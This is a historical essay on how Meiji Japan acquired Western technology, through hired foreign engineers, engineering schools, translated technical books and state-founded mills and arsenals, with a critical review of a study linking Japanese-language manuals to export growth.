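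Tatsumi Hajime, the 13-year-old son of a samurai, entered the reopened school that year. He learned French first, then studied mathematics, physics and chemistry under Paul Sarda, a French engineer whom the yard hired in 1873 as a full-time teacher. In 1877 he and his classmates went on to the French naval engineering school at Cherbourg. Tatsumi returned in 1881 after eleven years of training, seven in Japan and four in France. He taught briefly at Yokosuka and worked as a naval architect until 1903.

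The French had left five years before he came back, so the Navy Ministry did not wait until its best-trained engineers were ready. Hashimoto attributes the dismissals to money and control. Dismissing the French so early left the yard short of expertise. After Sarda left, nobody there could teach the intermediate subjects, so the navy sent those students to the University of Tokyo. The yard began to hire British engineers, and in 1886 the navy brought in another Frenchman, Louis-Émile Bertin, to design warships. But by then Bertin could rely on assistants trained at Yokosuka, and Tatsumi went to France to supervise the building of ships Bertin had designed. Japanese engineers could run a yard and oversee construction, but the navy still looked abroad for its most important designs.

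### The Imperial College of Engineering

The Ministry of Public Works employed more foreigners than any other ministry. Hashimoto's *Views from England* explains that the government set it up in 1870 on the advice of Edmund Morel, the British engineer who supervised Japan's first railways. To replace its foreign employees, the ministry founded an engineering school that opened in 1873 and later became the Imperial College of Engineering. Its head was Henry Dyer, a young Scottish engineer who had studied under William Rankine in Glasgow.

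Students learned in English from Rankine's engineering manuals and spent long periods working in mines and companies. The college thus taught codified and tacit knowledge together, whereas the Yokosuka school concentrated on basic science. The course lasted six years, and the first 23 students graduated in 1879. By 1886, when the college became part of the Imperial University, 211 students had graduated, according to Wada (2024), *Seeking employment during Japan's early industrialisation*.

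Graduates who entered government service started at no more than 30 yen a month, about a tenth of what the average foreign engineer earned. They had less experience, but at that salary a ministry could afford to let them learn on the job.

Finding work for the graduates proved harder than training them. Students on government grants had to serve the ministry for seven years after graduating. But budget cuts began before the first class had finished, and in 1882 the ministry released grant students from this duty because it could not employ them all. Private firms offered few jobs. In 1880 Japan had 86 engineers, all in public service, and in 1890 it still had fewer than 500. Of 25 chemistry graduates of the college, only two joined private firms.

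Iwasaki Hikomatsu, a mechanical engineer who graduated in 1883, could not find a job until a personal contact got him into the navy. Kadono Chōkurō entered the college in 1885, trained as a railway engineer at the state's expense and finished in 1891, but the state had no post for him. He went to the United States, and when he returned in 1896 several employers wanted him. Wada takes such stories from memoirs and treats them with caution, because successful men tend to exaggerate their early struggles and those who failed rarely publish memoirs.

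Critics had predicted this trouble when the college was founded. Its champion, Yamao Yōzō, answered that "if you create people, they will find industry". It took about twenty years to prove him right. By 1900 more engineers worked in private firms than in government. The firms that hired them seem to have benefited. In a comparison of cotton mills in 1893 and 1898, cited by Juhász and colleagues, mills with at least one college-educated engineer had more spindles, higher productivity and better returns. The engineers may not have caused all of the difference, since the more successful mills could also best afford to hire them.

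### The Iwakura Mission and study abroad

Japan also sent students abroad with the Iwakura Mission. They later helped modernize the country, and the mission brought home many books.

The government also supported other students. Study abroad never took more than 0.20 percent of annual spending in the 1870s, about a tenth of what foreign salaries cost in 1876. That figure excludes the cost of the years of schooling a student needed before leaving. Tatsumi could follow lectures at Cherbourg because French teachers in Yokosuka had already taught him the language and the mathematics. Foreign teachers in Japan and study abroad therefore worked best together.

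### Elementary schools

Students also needed good elementary schooling to benefit much from advanced schools. Elementary schooling became compulsory in 1872, but many parents refused to send their children. In an 1877 report, the Education Ministry admitted that people did not yet see education as useful. The government persisted, and in 1880 it spent 11 percent of its budget on education. The curriculum reserved at least 40 percent of class time for scientific subjects, more than in any other country at the time.

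Juhász and colleagues put school enrolment at 39.9 percent of boys and 15.1 percent of girls in 1874, and 58.2 and 22.6 percent in 1879. Their figures for 1890, 90.6 and 71.7 percent, are probably misdated. In the Education Ministry's series, as historians usually cite it, enrolment in 1890 was about 65 percent for boys and 31 percent for girls, and it reached the higher level only in 1900.

Juhász and colleagues conclude that most young Japanese men could have read technical books by the 1880s. They rely partly on army examinations of 1909, when more than 90 percent of conscripts in all but one prefecture could write a formal letter. But a man of twenty in 1909 had gone to school in the 1890s or later, so mass literacy probably came a decade or more after they suggest. The delay may have mattered less for the first factories, which needed a few engineers and foremen who could read a manual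 more than they needed a literate workforce.

### Bad hires and clashing systems

Few officials could judge a foreigner's skill or honesty, since they were hiring him for knowledge they lacked. In the best-known mistake, the government engaged a Briton, Horatio Nelson Lay, in 1870 to raise a railway loan in London. He agreed to lend Japan the money at 12 percent interest, offered the bonds to investors at 9 percent, and meant to keep the difference. The government cancelled his commission when it found out.

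Foreigners had complaints too. Willem van Kattendyke, a Dutchman who taught at the naval school in Nagasaki from 1857, ordered supplies for a repair to arrive at high tide, but they came late. One of his workers turned up once and never came back. According to Hashimoto, many foreign engineers had similar trouble, because Japanese workers were not used to working by the clock.

Hiring from several countries also left Japan with incompatible systems. The French had built the Yokosuka shipyard in metric units, while the rest of the navy, trained by British instructors, used British units. Francis Elgar, a British engineer who advised the navy, recommended a single system, but the yard kept metric units because they made calculation easier. The yard's school had taught in French and began switching to English in 1878.

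### Why the experts came

Pay was the most obvious attraction. Uemura finds that foreign skilled workers in Japan earned about 1.5 times as much as Britons at the Norwegian textile company in 1866 and 2.3 times as much in 1872. Silver then lost value, and by 1881 the ratio was 1.8. The number of foreigners in Japan also tended to be higher a year after pay in pounds was high, with a correlation of about 0.8. But this is based on fewer than twenty yearly figures, and Japan's shrinking need for foreigners could have lowered both their pay and their number. The consular courts may also have made the move feel safer.

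Britain banned its skilled artisans from working abroad until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. By the 1860s the leading countries saw more profit in selling their expertise. Léon Roches, the French envoy who arranged the Yokosuka project, wrote to his foreign minister that Japan would become a market for France, as China was for Britain. He also wanted Japanese silk for French weavers, at a time when nearly 90 percent of Japan's silk exports went to Britain. British firms and lenders had similar reasons to help with railways, and Britain supplied the first line's finance, carriages and chief engineer.

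France and Britain competed for influence, so neither could deny Japan expertise by refusing alone. But their rivalry had limits. When the shogunate asked France to train its navy too, Roches declined to avoid offending Britain and advised the shogunate to ask the British.

Much of what the experts taught was also not secret. The textbooks at Japan's engineering schools were mostly mid-century British works that anyone could buy. This helps explain why foreigners were willing to teach railways or cotton spinning, but it is a weaker explanation for their help with a naval dockyard. Leading countries probably did not see Japan as a military danger in the 1860s, though some foreigners expected it to become an economic rival. Perry had predicted that the Japanese would become powerful competitors in mechanical industry.

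China hired the same kind of experts as Japan. Frenchmen directed the building of the Fuzhou Shipyard, and in 1868 the French proposed lending it an architect from Yokosuka for three months. When Fuzhou's construction director visited Yokosuka in 1871, Verny wrote home enviously that Fuzhou had three times his budget. Access to foreign engineers therefore cannot explain why Japan pulled ahead. Yokosuka had less money, but Japan's central government reopened its school, sent its students abroad and gave them posts when they returned.

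## Technical books in Japanese and the evidence that they mattered

The hired foreigners mostly taught in their own languages. Tatsumi Hajime had to learn French before he could study shipbuilding, and students at the Imperial College of Engineering worked in English. This suited a few hundred future engineers, but a dyer or mill owner who wanted to use Western methods needed books in Japanese, and in the 1850s there were almost none.

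By 1890 more technical books were available in Japanese than had been available in German or Italian in 1870. In a manuscript dated November 2025, Juhász and colleagues argue that this explains much of a sudden change in Japan's trade. From 1868 to 1883 manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports, with no upward trend. The share then rose steadily until 1896 and settled at around 60 percent. None of the other economies they studied shifted as far towards manufactures between 1880 and 1910.

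### A word for the telegraph

European translators could usually keep a technical word almost unchanged. "Telegraph" is *télégraphe* in French and *Telegraf* in German, and readers of all three languages know other words built from the same Greek roots. Japanese had no such roots and no words for a railway or a steam engine. A translator could spell out the foreign sounds, as Arabic did with *tiligraaf*, but a page full of these words would have been useless to anyone who didn't already know English.

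Japanese translators instead used Chinese characters, whose meanings educated Japanese already knew. Translators could combine these characters into technical terms, as Europeans did with Greek and Latin roots. In 1866 Fukuzawa Yukichi, later one of the best-known government translators, joined *den*, the character for "electric", to *shin*, the character for "message", to form *denshin*, which became the word for telegraph. A reader might not guess the meaning at first sight but would easily remember it after one explanation.

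Translators also had to agree on terms. If one book used "electric message" and another used "lightning letter", a reader could think they were different machines, but no translator had much reason to give up his own term for a rival's. The shogunate gave this problem to the Bureau for the Inspection of Barbarian Books. In 1862 the Bureau published a pocket English-Japanese dictionary, but printed only 200 copies. A reprint in 1866 reached many more people. A dictionary with two to three times as many words, including a good deal of technical vocabulary, was printed in 1871 and went on official sale in 1873.

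Sakuma Shōzan, a military thinker who had annotated a history of the Opium War, had argued for such a dictionary in 1858. He wanted people to read "barbarian books as they read their own language", so that they would know the enemy.

To see whether the dictionaries helped, Juhász and colleagues counted new words in the *Nihon Kokugo Daijiten*, a historical dictionary of 300,000 words that gives the first known use of each. Before the 1860s, about 100 new words appeared a year. That number hardly changed after Perry's men brought a working locomotive, a telegraph and cameras in 1854. After the dictionaries of 1862 and 1866, the number rose to about 500 a year, and after the 1871 dictionary to more than 1,000.

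The timing fits, but the count probably exaggerates the effect. A historical dictionary dates words by their earliest use in surviving documents, and an English-Japanese dictionary contains many words that nobody had written down before. Japan also printed far more after 1868.

### Who translated the books

Before there were dictionaries, a reader without English might need two translations. Shimazu Nariakira, the lord of Satsuma, showed an English book to his technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu. Ishikawa read Dutch but not English, so he sent it to Nagasaki, where a translator took a year to put it into Dutch. The book, which turned out to be about cotton spinning, led to Japan's first modern spinning mill, which opened in 1867. Juhász and colleagues count eleven years between Ishikawa's appointment and the mill, and treat the case as a clear example of a language barrier. But the translation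 took only one of those years, so other obstacles must have caused most of the delay.

Private publishers had little reason to pay for this work. A translator might spend a year on a manual, and no one could stop a competitor from paraphrasing the translation and selling the result. Markets tend to supply too little of such public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which suppliers can't easily keep from people who don't pay.

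The Meiji government filled much of the gap. Juhász and colleagues looked up the translators of technical books published between 1870 and 1885 in biographical dictionaries, and found that 74 percent of those they could identify worked for the government. They consider this a minimum, because the dictionaries don't list every job a person held. It could also be too high, since officials were probably more likely than private translators to get an entry. Officials may also have translated books in their own time, so the figure is better evidence of who did the translating than of who paid for it.

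Translation also helped the government raise revenue. Kanda Takahira, who had translated a book on economics before the Restoration and became a senior Meiji official, was an early advocate of the new land tax. By 1884 Japan was collecting about eight times as much tax per head as China.

From 1600 to 1860, Japan's stock of technical books grew 1.6 percent a year, doubling every 44 years. From 1870 to 1900 it grew 8.8 percent a year, doubling every eight years. Japanese libraries list only 8 translations of Western technical books from 1500 to 1860, and 608 by 1900.

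Eight looks low for a country where generations of scholars had read Dutch. The count is low partly because Juhász and colleagues leave out medicine and basic science, which many of those scholars studied. They count books on applied science, industry, technology, commerce and agriculture, which a business could use directly.

Most of the new books were not translations. The National Diet Library alone holds 2,823 technical books in Japanese published by 1890, while all the libraries together hold only 608 translations published by 1900. Translations therefore made up at most about a fifth of the 1890 total, and Japanese authors wrote the rest. Many of their books may have drawn on Western works, but a book on rice growing or bookkeeping may have owed little to British industry.

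Some of the translations reached factories. An American manual for a family knitting machine appeared in Japanese in 1873, and two guides to Western dyeing followed in 1878. Several large spinning companies ran schools for their male workers, whose textbooks were mainly translated catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, the English firm that made the machines.

### Technical books in 33 languages

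Juhász and colleagues compared Japan with the rest of the world by searching library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages, including the 20 with the most speakers. They used a national library's catalogue where they could. For languages such as Arabic and Russian, they used WorldCat, a joint catalogue of more than 15,000 libraries.

In 1870, 84 percent of the technical books in the study were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Readers of Chinese, Hindi and Turkish were not much better off, although their libraries held many books on other subjects.

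Japanese was then in the same position. Ten years later the National Diet Library's collection had reached 706 books, about half the number that existed in Spanish in 1870. By 1890 it had grown fourfold to 2,823, more than existed in 1870 in any European language except English and French. By 1910 no other language outside Europe had come close.

These counts depend on what libraries kept and catalogued, so small differences between languages mean little. The English total is almost certainly too low, because the British Library closed its catalogue to this kind of search after a cyberattack in 2023 and Juhász and colleagues used the Library of Congress instead. But the gap between thousands of books and a few dozen is too wide for missing records to explain.

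Chinese characters made it easier to invent technical words, but they cannot explain why Japan published so many more technical books than China. Chinese translators had the same characters, and the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai had its own translation bureau.

### How the study scores an industry

Juhász and colleagues compared industries within Japan, because so much else changed there between 1870 and 1900 that a rise in books followed by a rise in exports proves little. British inventors had transformed cotton spinning but had barely changed charcoal burning. If access to technical knowledge mattered, cotton spinners had more to gain from it than charcoal burners, so spinners' exports should have grown faster.

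To measure how much each industry had to gain, they compared 460 English-language manuals, sorted by industry and mostly from the mid-nineteenth century, with short summaries of every British patent issued between 1780 and 1852. They called the similarity between an industry's manuals and the patents its British Patent Relevance.

A computer first turned the texts into lists of numbers, one for the patents and one for each industry, with an entry for every term. It dropped common words, cut the others down to their stems and counted single words and pairs of words, such as "steam engine". It then gave more weight to terms that appeared in fewer books.

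Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists match. To compute it, one multiplies each entry in the first list by the matching entry in the second, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if both lists contain the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no terms in common.

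An example with invented numbers and only three words shows the calculation:

| Text | "spindle" | "steam" | "hearth" | Length | Similarity to patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | – |
| Yarn manuals | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Charcoal manuals | 0 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 0.31 |

For yarn, the products add up to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and 24 divided by 5 × 5 is 0.96. For charcoal, the only shared word is "steam", so the sum is 4 × 5 = 20, and 20 divided by 5 × 13 is 0.31. The charcoal manuals mention steam more often than the yarn manuals do, but they are mostly about something else. Dividing by the lengths also gives long manuals no advantage over short ones.

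Real lists have many entries, so real scores are much lower. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and spices, lead and charcoal scored lowest, at about 0.007.

Juhász and colleagues had a good reason to use English manuals instead of Japanese ones, since the government may have chosen to translate books for the industries it expected to do well. A score based on Japanese books would then have been high in those industries whether or not the books helped them. The researchers used old patents because countries in this period adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention.

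### Scores and export growth

They then tested whether industries with higher scores had faster export growth between about 1880 and 1910. In simplified form, the equation is:

growth of an industry's exports = a constant for the country + β × the industry's score + everything else

Among 71 Japanese industries, those that scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) higher had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster. This difference is β, and its margin of error runs from about 6 to 19 points.

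Over 25 years, exports that grow by 5 percent a year roughly triple, while exports that grow by 17 percent a year increase about fiftyfold. Growth that fast is possible only for industries that start from very little, as many of Japan's did. The score accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in growth between industries, and many other things affected which ones did well. Juhász and colleagues also used trade flows to estimate productivity and found a smaller gap of 1.2 percentage points a year.

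They next ran the comparison for 36 other countries and colonies. On average, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with export growth 3 percentage points a year slower. The relation was much more favourable in places that mainly spoke English, French, German or Italian than elsewhere. It was negative in the poorest third of countries.

Juhász and colleagues conclude that Japan's pattern resembled that of the countries with many technical books, but the resemblance is weaker than this suggests. Their coefficients add up to a difference of about 0.8 points a year for the places that spoke the four languages and about minus 7 points for the rest, both far from Japan's 12. They explain that Japan, as a latecomer, had more to learn from old British patents. This is plausible, but Japan is still the only country where the effect was anywhere near this size.

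Their comparison over time is more convincing. They measured export growth from 1875 to 1880, then from 1875 to 1885, and so on up to 1910. In the first five years, industries with high scores grew more slowly than the others, as in most poor countries. By 1890 there was no clear relation. By 1895 the high-scoring industries were growing faster, and the relation remained positive up to 1910, though it slowly weakened. Juhász and colleagues suspect this was because Japan was moving on to newer technologies.

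A permanent feature of Japan, such as its coal or the literacy it inherited from the Tokugawa period, would not easily produce such a reversal. The early result is less certain than the later one. Exports of many goods were tiny in 1875, so their growth rates over the next five years swung widely.

### Other explanations for the export surge

The first version of the study appeared in 2024 and soon drew praise. *Not Lost In Translation* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called it "remarkable". *The transformative power of translation*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, included the judgment that the study gives a "truly compelling answer" for this one case.

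Juhász and colleagues tested several objections themselves:

| Objection | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan was simply late to adopt steam power | Accounted for each industry's use of steam, from French data of the 1860s | The estimate held |
| The result only reflects the difference between factories and farms | Kept manufacturing industries only | The estimate held |
| One booming sector explains everything | Left out textiles, then iron and metal goods | The estimate held |
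| Japan was simply selling to its neighbours | Left out exports to Asia | The estimate held |
| The patents chosen were too old or too British | Used later British patents and American ones | 11 to 12 points a year |

They don't test the effect of Japan's currency. The yen followed the price of silver, and between the early 1870s and 1897, when Japan adopted the gold standard, it lost about half its value against gold currencies such as the pound. This made Japanese goods cheaper in Britain, France and the United States, and British goods more expensive in Japan, while the unequal treaties kept most Japanese import duties at 5 percent. The industries that competed with British factories gained most from this protection, and they tend to have high scores. The timing also fits, because the share of manufactures in exports stopped rising in 1896, just before the yen stopped falling.

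However, China also used silver, as did India until 1893, and Juhász and colleagues found no such pattern in the rest of Asia. A cheap currency may therefore have helped Japanese manufacturers who already knew how to run modern factories, but it was evidently not enough without that knowledge.

The Matsukata deflation is harder to dismiss as a cause of the timing. Prices fell in the early 1880s, the government restored confidence in its paper money, and the share of manufactures began to rise in 1884. Lower prices and wages made exports cheaper, and stable money made it easier to plan a factory. Juhász and colleagues argue that the Meiji reforms came too early to explain a surge after 1883, since most of the important ones were in place by 1875. That argument does not apply to Matsukata's policy, which began in 1881. They also point out that bond prices in London barely moved when Japan founded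 its central bank, but those prices are a poor measure of a Japanese exporter's costs. But the deflation affected the whole economy, so it doesn't by itself explain why the industries closest to British patents grew fastest. Cheap labour could explain it, because textile mills used so much labour, but the estimate held when textiles were excluded.

The size of the surge also depends on whether raw silk counts as a manufacture. For their comparison between countries, Juhász and colleagues use a modern trade classification that treats cloth and machinery as manufactures and textile fibres, including raw silk, as raw materials. But raw silk is a thread that workers have to reel from cocoons, and in the Meiji period more and more of them did so in factories, some with European equipment. If reeled silk counts as a manufacture, Japan was already a large exporter of manufactures in the 1870s, and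 the change after 1883 looks smaller. The series for Japan alone comes from a 1935 statistical survey, and Juhász and colleagues don't explain in the main text how that survey classified silk. Reclassifying silk would probably change the 12-point estimate very little, because silk would be only one or two of the 71 industries.

The most serious doubt is that the books may have followed industry, since publishers print more manuals when there are more factory managers to buy them. Juhász and colleagues can only place the year when Japan had enough technical books somewhere in the 1880s. Exports began to shift in 1884, when the library's collection was still well short of its 1890 size. Readers also needed time to raise money, order machines and train workers before they could export anything.

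They answer that the score contains no information about Japanese books, so demand for books in Japan cannot have influenced it. This is true, but it limits what the score can show. They did not count Japanese books for each industry, so they showed that the industries with the most to learn from Britain grew fastest, and only after about 1890, but not that the industries with the most Japanese books did.

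Anything else that brought British methods to Japan would have produced the same pattern. Imported machines came with instructions and often with a fitter. The Imperial College of Engineering was also producing its first graduates when the number of books began to rise sharply, and they had read their manuals in English. The comparison between industries is therefore strong evidence that Japan learned Western techniques unusually well, but weaker evidence that it did so mainly through books in Japanese.

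Juhász and colleagues argue that codified knowledge in a country's own language was necessary for industrialization, not that it was sufficient, which is a more limited claim than some of their admirers make. They illustrate the difference with China after 1949. Zhou Enlai, the first premier of the People's Republic, had studied in Japan, and his government published many Russian textbooks in Chinese. China had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s. But its income per head in 1961, after the disaster of the Great Leap Forward, was barely higher than in 1950, and sustained growth began only after 1976.

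## Factories and arsenals, and how far Japan had caught up by 1905

A foreign instructor or a translated manual could teach a mill owner how a machine worked, but the owner still had to find power, raw materials, workers and customers. Few Japanese owners managed all of this in the early 1870s. The government offered private firms technical help, easy credit and subsidies, but Austin and Best (2022), in *Early Meiji Japan and Public History*, call the effort a failure. Many of the firms went bankrupt because their owners knew too little about finance and foreign trade. These failures pushed the government to do more of the work itself.

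### The Tomioka silk mill

Raw silk was Japan's largest export from the opening of the ports until the 1930s. To make it, workers soften cocoons in hot water and reel the filaments of several together into one thread. Farm families did this by hand, and their thread was often too uneven for Western looms. In 1872 the government opened a steam-powered reeling mill at Tomioka, in a silk district north-west of Tokyo. Paul Brunat, a French silk expert, chose the site and the machines, and a draughtsman from the Yokosuka dockyard drew the plans. The mill had 300 reeling basins, more than most mills in Europe.

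French women came to teach the reelers, but at first few families would send their daughters. A rumour had spread that the French drank young women's blood, perhaps because people had seen them drink red wine. The mill's director enrolled his own daughter to show it was safe. Many of the women who followed her came from samurai families.

Tomioka often lost money, and in 1893 the government sold it to Mitsui, an old merchant house. It was more useful as a school, because trained reelers went home and taught others. Wada Ei, a samurai's daughter, spent about a year there and then instructed women at a new mill in her home district in Nagano. Most local mills could not afford French equipment, so they used wooden frames instead of iron, pottery basins instead of metal, and often a water wheel instead of a steam engine. The economic historian Konosuke Odaka, whom Ohno follows, calls such combinations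 "hybrid technology" and thinks much of Meiji industry depended on them.

Since foreign traders could not leave the treaty settlements, Japanese merchants bought silk in the villages for them. According to Ohno, these merchants also lent producers money and helped them buy machines. Some added water to the silk to make it heavier. Foreign buyers complained, and the government eventually imposed quality standards.

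### The small cotton mills and Osaka Spinning

Silk exports brought foreign money into Japan, but the country spent much of it on British and Indian cotton yarn. The government wanted Japanese mills to replace these imports. In the late 1870s it bought British machinery in sets of 2,000 spindles, the rotating rods that twist fibres into yarn. It ran some of the mills itself and sold other sets to local owners on easy terms, but nearly all the mills struggled.

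Shibusawa Eiichi, a banker and former finance official who helped found hundreds of companies, thought that a different kind of mill could succeed. In 1877 he wrote to Yamanobe Takeo, a 26-year-old Japanese student of economics and insurance in London whom he had never met, and asked him to study cotton spinning instead. Yamanobe agreed and took courses at King's College, but learned only theory there. He then moved to Manchester and advertised in the newspapers, offering to pay any mill that would train him. One owner finally let him work in his factory for eight months. Shibusawa sent Yamanobe 1,500 yen, and later remembered it as a huge sum even for himself.

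Yamanobe ordered machines and steam engines in Britain and went home. Shibusawa raised 250,000 yen from merchants and former lords, and his own bank lent the working capital. The Osaka Spinning Mill opened in 1883, with Yamanobe as chief engineer.

| | State-backed mills, around 1880 | Osaka Spinning Mill, 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,000 spindles | 10,500 spindles |
| Power | Mostly water | Steam |
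| Hours | Limited by the flow of the river | Day and night |
| Place | Wherever there was a suitable river | A large city with many workers |
| Cotton | Japanese | Chinese, later Indian |
| Technical direction | Little expert knowledge | An engineer trained in Britain |

The larger size spread the cost of an engine and an engineer over more yarn, and night work did the same for the cost of the whole mill. If the owners expect a return of 10 percent a year on their 250,000 yen, they need a profit of 25,000 yen. If the mill spins 2,500 bales a year by day (an invented figure), they need 10 yen of profit from each bale. With a night shift it spins 5,000 bales, and they need only 5 yen from each. This was a large advantage in a country where capital was scarce and labour cheap.

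Chinese cotton was cheaper than Japanese cotton. The government helped the mills by abolishing the export tax on yarn in 1894 and the import duty on raw cotton in 1896. Ohno notes that this hurt people who still spun Japanese cotton by the old methods.

The mill also had customers nearby. Hand weavers in the countryside were already buying imported yarn, and Japanese working clothes needed thick thread, whereas British cloth was mostly thin. Osaka Spinning made a profit from the start, although it opened during the Matsukata deflation. In its early years it paid out roughly half of its profit and reinvested the rest. By 1897 Japan exported more cotton yarn than it imported.

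### Why the mills succeeded

Other investors soon copied Osaka Spinning, and some hired engineers with similar training. Kikuchi Kyōzō, a graduate of the Imperial College of Engineering, directed the technical side of three new companies, Hirano, Amagasaki and Settsu. Itō Denshichi had struggled with one of the 2,000-spindle mills. With Shibusawa's help he formed a larger company, Mie Spinning, and hired another graduate of the college. By 1907 Mie had more than 13,000 workers, the most of any spinning company in Japan.

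Braguinsky (2015), in *Knowledge diffusion and industry growth*, traced the technical knowledge of the early mills to individual engineers. He concluded that the industry succeeded, after a decade of failure, because it found the right engineers and because competition rewarded talent. The point about engineers fits the history well, since the failed mills had imported machines too. Tracing engineers from mill to mill is better evidence for it than simply comparing the small mills with Osaka Spinning, because the small mills also lacked steam power and enough spindles.

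Competition seems to have mattered most once the cotton-spinning industry had grown. Braguinsky and Hounshell, in *Spinning Tales about Japanese Cotton Spinning*, argue that historians have exaggerated how easily the best technology spread and how much the Japanese merely imitated it. They emphasize competition, including how mills and machines passed to other owners. A recession around 1900 gave the better firms many chances to take over the others, and the number of modern spinning mills fell from 78 in 1899 to 49 in 1904.

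Yet rival mills also shared technical information. Rose, Braguinsky and Ohyama, in *Cooperative Technology Adoption Under Global Competition*, explain this with a model of firms that sell at a price they cannot influence. Such a firm loses nothing when a competitor improves, just as a wheat farmer loses nothing by helping a neighbour. The model probably fits the 1880s better than later decades, because by 1904 a few large companies dominated the industry. Choi, in *Reconsidering the Innovations in the Meiji Cotton Spinners' Growth Strategy*, gives more credit to business leaders who planned for competition abroad. Shibusawa's letter to Yamanobe is a good example, though it is hard to say how many other owners thought that far ahead.

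By 1910 Japanese mills used their machines almost as well as British mills did. According to figures that Juhász and colleagues take from the economic historian Gregory Clark, Japan's modern textile mills produced 96 percent as much per unit of capital as Britain's, and its weaving mills 98 percent. The figures for China were 79 and 66 percent.

According to Clark (1987), *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed*, one New England mill worker did as much work as 1.5 British workers or nearly 6 Japanese ones. A British worker therefore did the work of about four Japanese workers. Chinese workers did about as much work as Japanese ones, so Japan's advantage over China came from getting more out of its machines.

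Clark attributes the gaps between countries to local culture because he thinks machinery, management, training and cheap labour cannot explain them. His conclusion therefore depends on how well he measured those other causes. It also fits Japan's later history poorly. By 1973 the average Japanese worker in mining and manufacturing produced more than the average British one, so a culture that held workers back in 1910 would have had to change a great deal by then.

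### The women in the mills

Most mill workers were young women from farming families. Recruiters toured poor districts, and many paid parents an advance that the daughter had to work off. The women usually lived in company dormitories, which made leaving harder. In cotton mills they commonly worked shifts of about twelve hours and switched between days and nights every week or so. Silk mills rarely ran at night, but in the busy season the working day could last thirteen hours or more.

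Ohno reports that women in textile mills, domestic service and farm work earned about 55 to 65 percent of men's wages. Many silk mills ranked their reelers against each other, so one woman could raise her pay only at another's expense. Tuberculosis spread in the crowded dormitories. Women who caught it often went home and infected their families.

Many women ran away or refused to return when their contracts ended, and mills competed for experienced workers. Reelers at a silk mill in Kōfu went on strike in 1886 over longer hours and lower pay. But Parliament did not pass a Factory Act until 1911, and it took effect only in 1916. Night shifts made the cotton mills profitable, and the state left the women who worked them unprotected for almost half a century, until night work for women ended in 1929.

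### The sale of state enterprises

The government decided in 1880 to sell most of its factories and mines, mainly because it needed to cut spending. It first asked for high prices and found few buyers. In 1881 newspapers reported a plan to sell the government's property on the northern island of Hokkaido to a group of well-connected businessmen for a small fraction of what the government had spent on it. Public protests stopped the sale and contributed to that year's political crisis. After 1884 the government accepted easier terms, and sales sped up.

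Mitsubishi, a shipping company that had grown rich on government contracts, bought the Nagasaki shipyard, and the shipbuilder Kawasaki Shōzō bought the Kobe yard. The mining firm Furukawa bought mines in the north. Critics said the buyers paid too little, and some certainly did, though Mitsui paid more than 4 million yen for the Miike coal mine in 1888. Ohno finds it a little unfair to accuse the buyers of stealing, since many of the enterprises had lost money and became profitable only after the new owners reorganized them and invested more.

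The case for the sale is stronger if the state had already paid for the most expensive part, learning. Government factories had trained Japanese workers under foreign supervisors, and people who saw the machines running could judge whether to buy their own. The new owners got yards and mines with some experienced staff. They also faced less competition than they would have in an open market, because a few business groups ended up with most of the best properties.

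The state stayed active in the economy afterwards. Austin and Best report that its spending on buildings, railways and other fixed capital rose from 1.7 percent of national product in 1885–1889 to 4.5 percent in 1910–1914. From 1896 it also paid shipyards a subsidy for every ship above 700 tons, with Mitsubishi and Kawasaki receiving the most. By 1914 Japanese shipbuilders were launching about 80,000 tons a year, compared with barely 10,000 before the subsidies.

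### The steelworks at Yawata

A steel industry was harder to start than a cotton industry because a steelworks cost far more and could not begin small. A private company, Nihon Steel, tried around 1891, but its backers underestimated the capital it needed and could not borrow more in a recession. Speculators among them withdrew when no quick profit appeared. A senior official then asked Mitsui and Mitsubishi to build a steelworks, but both refused because it was too difficult.

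The navy wanted a steelworks in Japan. In 1891 Matsukata Masayoshi, then prime minister, told parliament that imported steel was expensive and that Japan might be unable to get it in an emergency. This was a clear case of defensive industrialization. The government began the project only after the war with China, using part of the indemnity China paid. It chose German equipment and a site near coal at Yawata, on the southern island of Kyushu.

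German engineers directed construction, and the first furnace started up in 1901. It stopped repeatedly and produced far less than it could. Investigators found that the works lacked proper ovens for turning coal into coke, the furnace's fuel, and that the iron ore did not suit the furnace. Engineers from Kamaishi, an older ironworks that the state had sold, adapted both the furnace and how its crews ran it. By 1905, Ohno writes, production was efficient and smooth.

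That probably overstates how good the works had become. Yamamura (1977), in *Success Illgotten*, notes that Yawata still had technical disadvantages against Western competitors during this decade. Kamaishi would have needed a duty of at least 30 percent to compete, far more than the treaties allowed. In the later Meiji period Japanese works supplied only about a fifth of the steel the country used, whereas France, Germany and the United States supplied 70 to 90 percent of their own while industrializing. Yawata had therefore only just begun to work properly when the war with Russia ended, and most of the steel in Japan's weapons came from abroad.

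### Did military spending help industry?

The government sold its mines and civilian yards but kept the arsenals and naval dockyards. In 1907 two army arsenals and three naval ones employed about 71,000 people. Shibaura, a private machinery maker that later became part of Toshiba, had 989.

Many economic historians thought this military spending slowed growth. It used tax money that households might otherwise have spent on food and clothes, or savings that might have built mills. Yamamura accepts these costs but objects that the scholars who counted them looked at national totals and ignored technology.

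In his account, arsenals and state shipyards imported foreign machines and methods when private firms could not, then passed them on to those firms. The private machinery trade began very small. At Ikegai, later a leading maker of machine tools, apprentices turned the flywheels by hand, and the firm's ten or so employees had not yet sold a machine. Spinning companies struggled to find anyone in Japan to make a suitable steam engine. Arsenals trained workers and made tools that such firms lacked. Once Japanese workshops could sell cheap lathes and steam engines, every industry that used them benefited.

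Workers who changed jobs spread these skills, many of them tacit. In a 1902 police survey of Tokyo machine shops, almost 30 percent of the men left within a year, and only about 4 percent stayed ten years or more. Ohno explains that ambitious craftsmen worked at one arsenal or state factory after another to learn as much as they could, then opened their own workshops. Some settled in Tokyo's Shiba district, close to the navy's weapons works.

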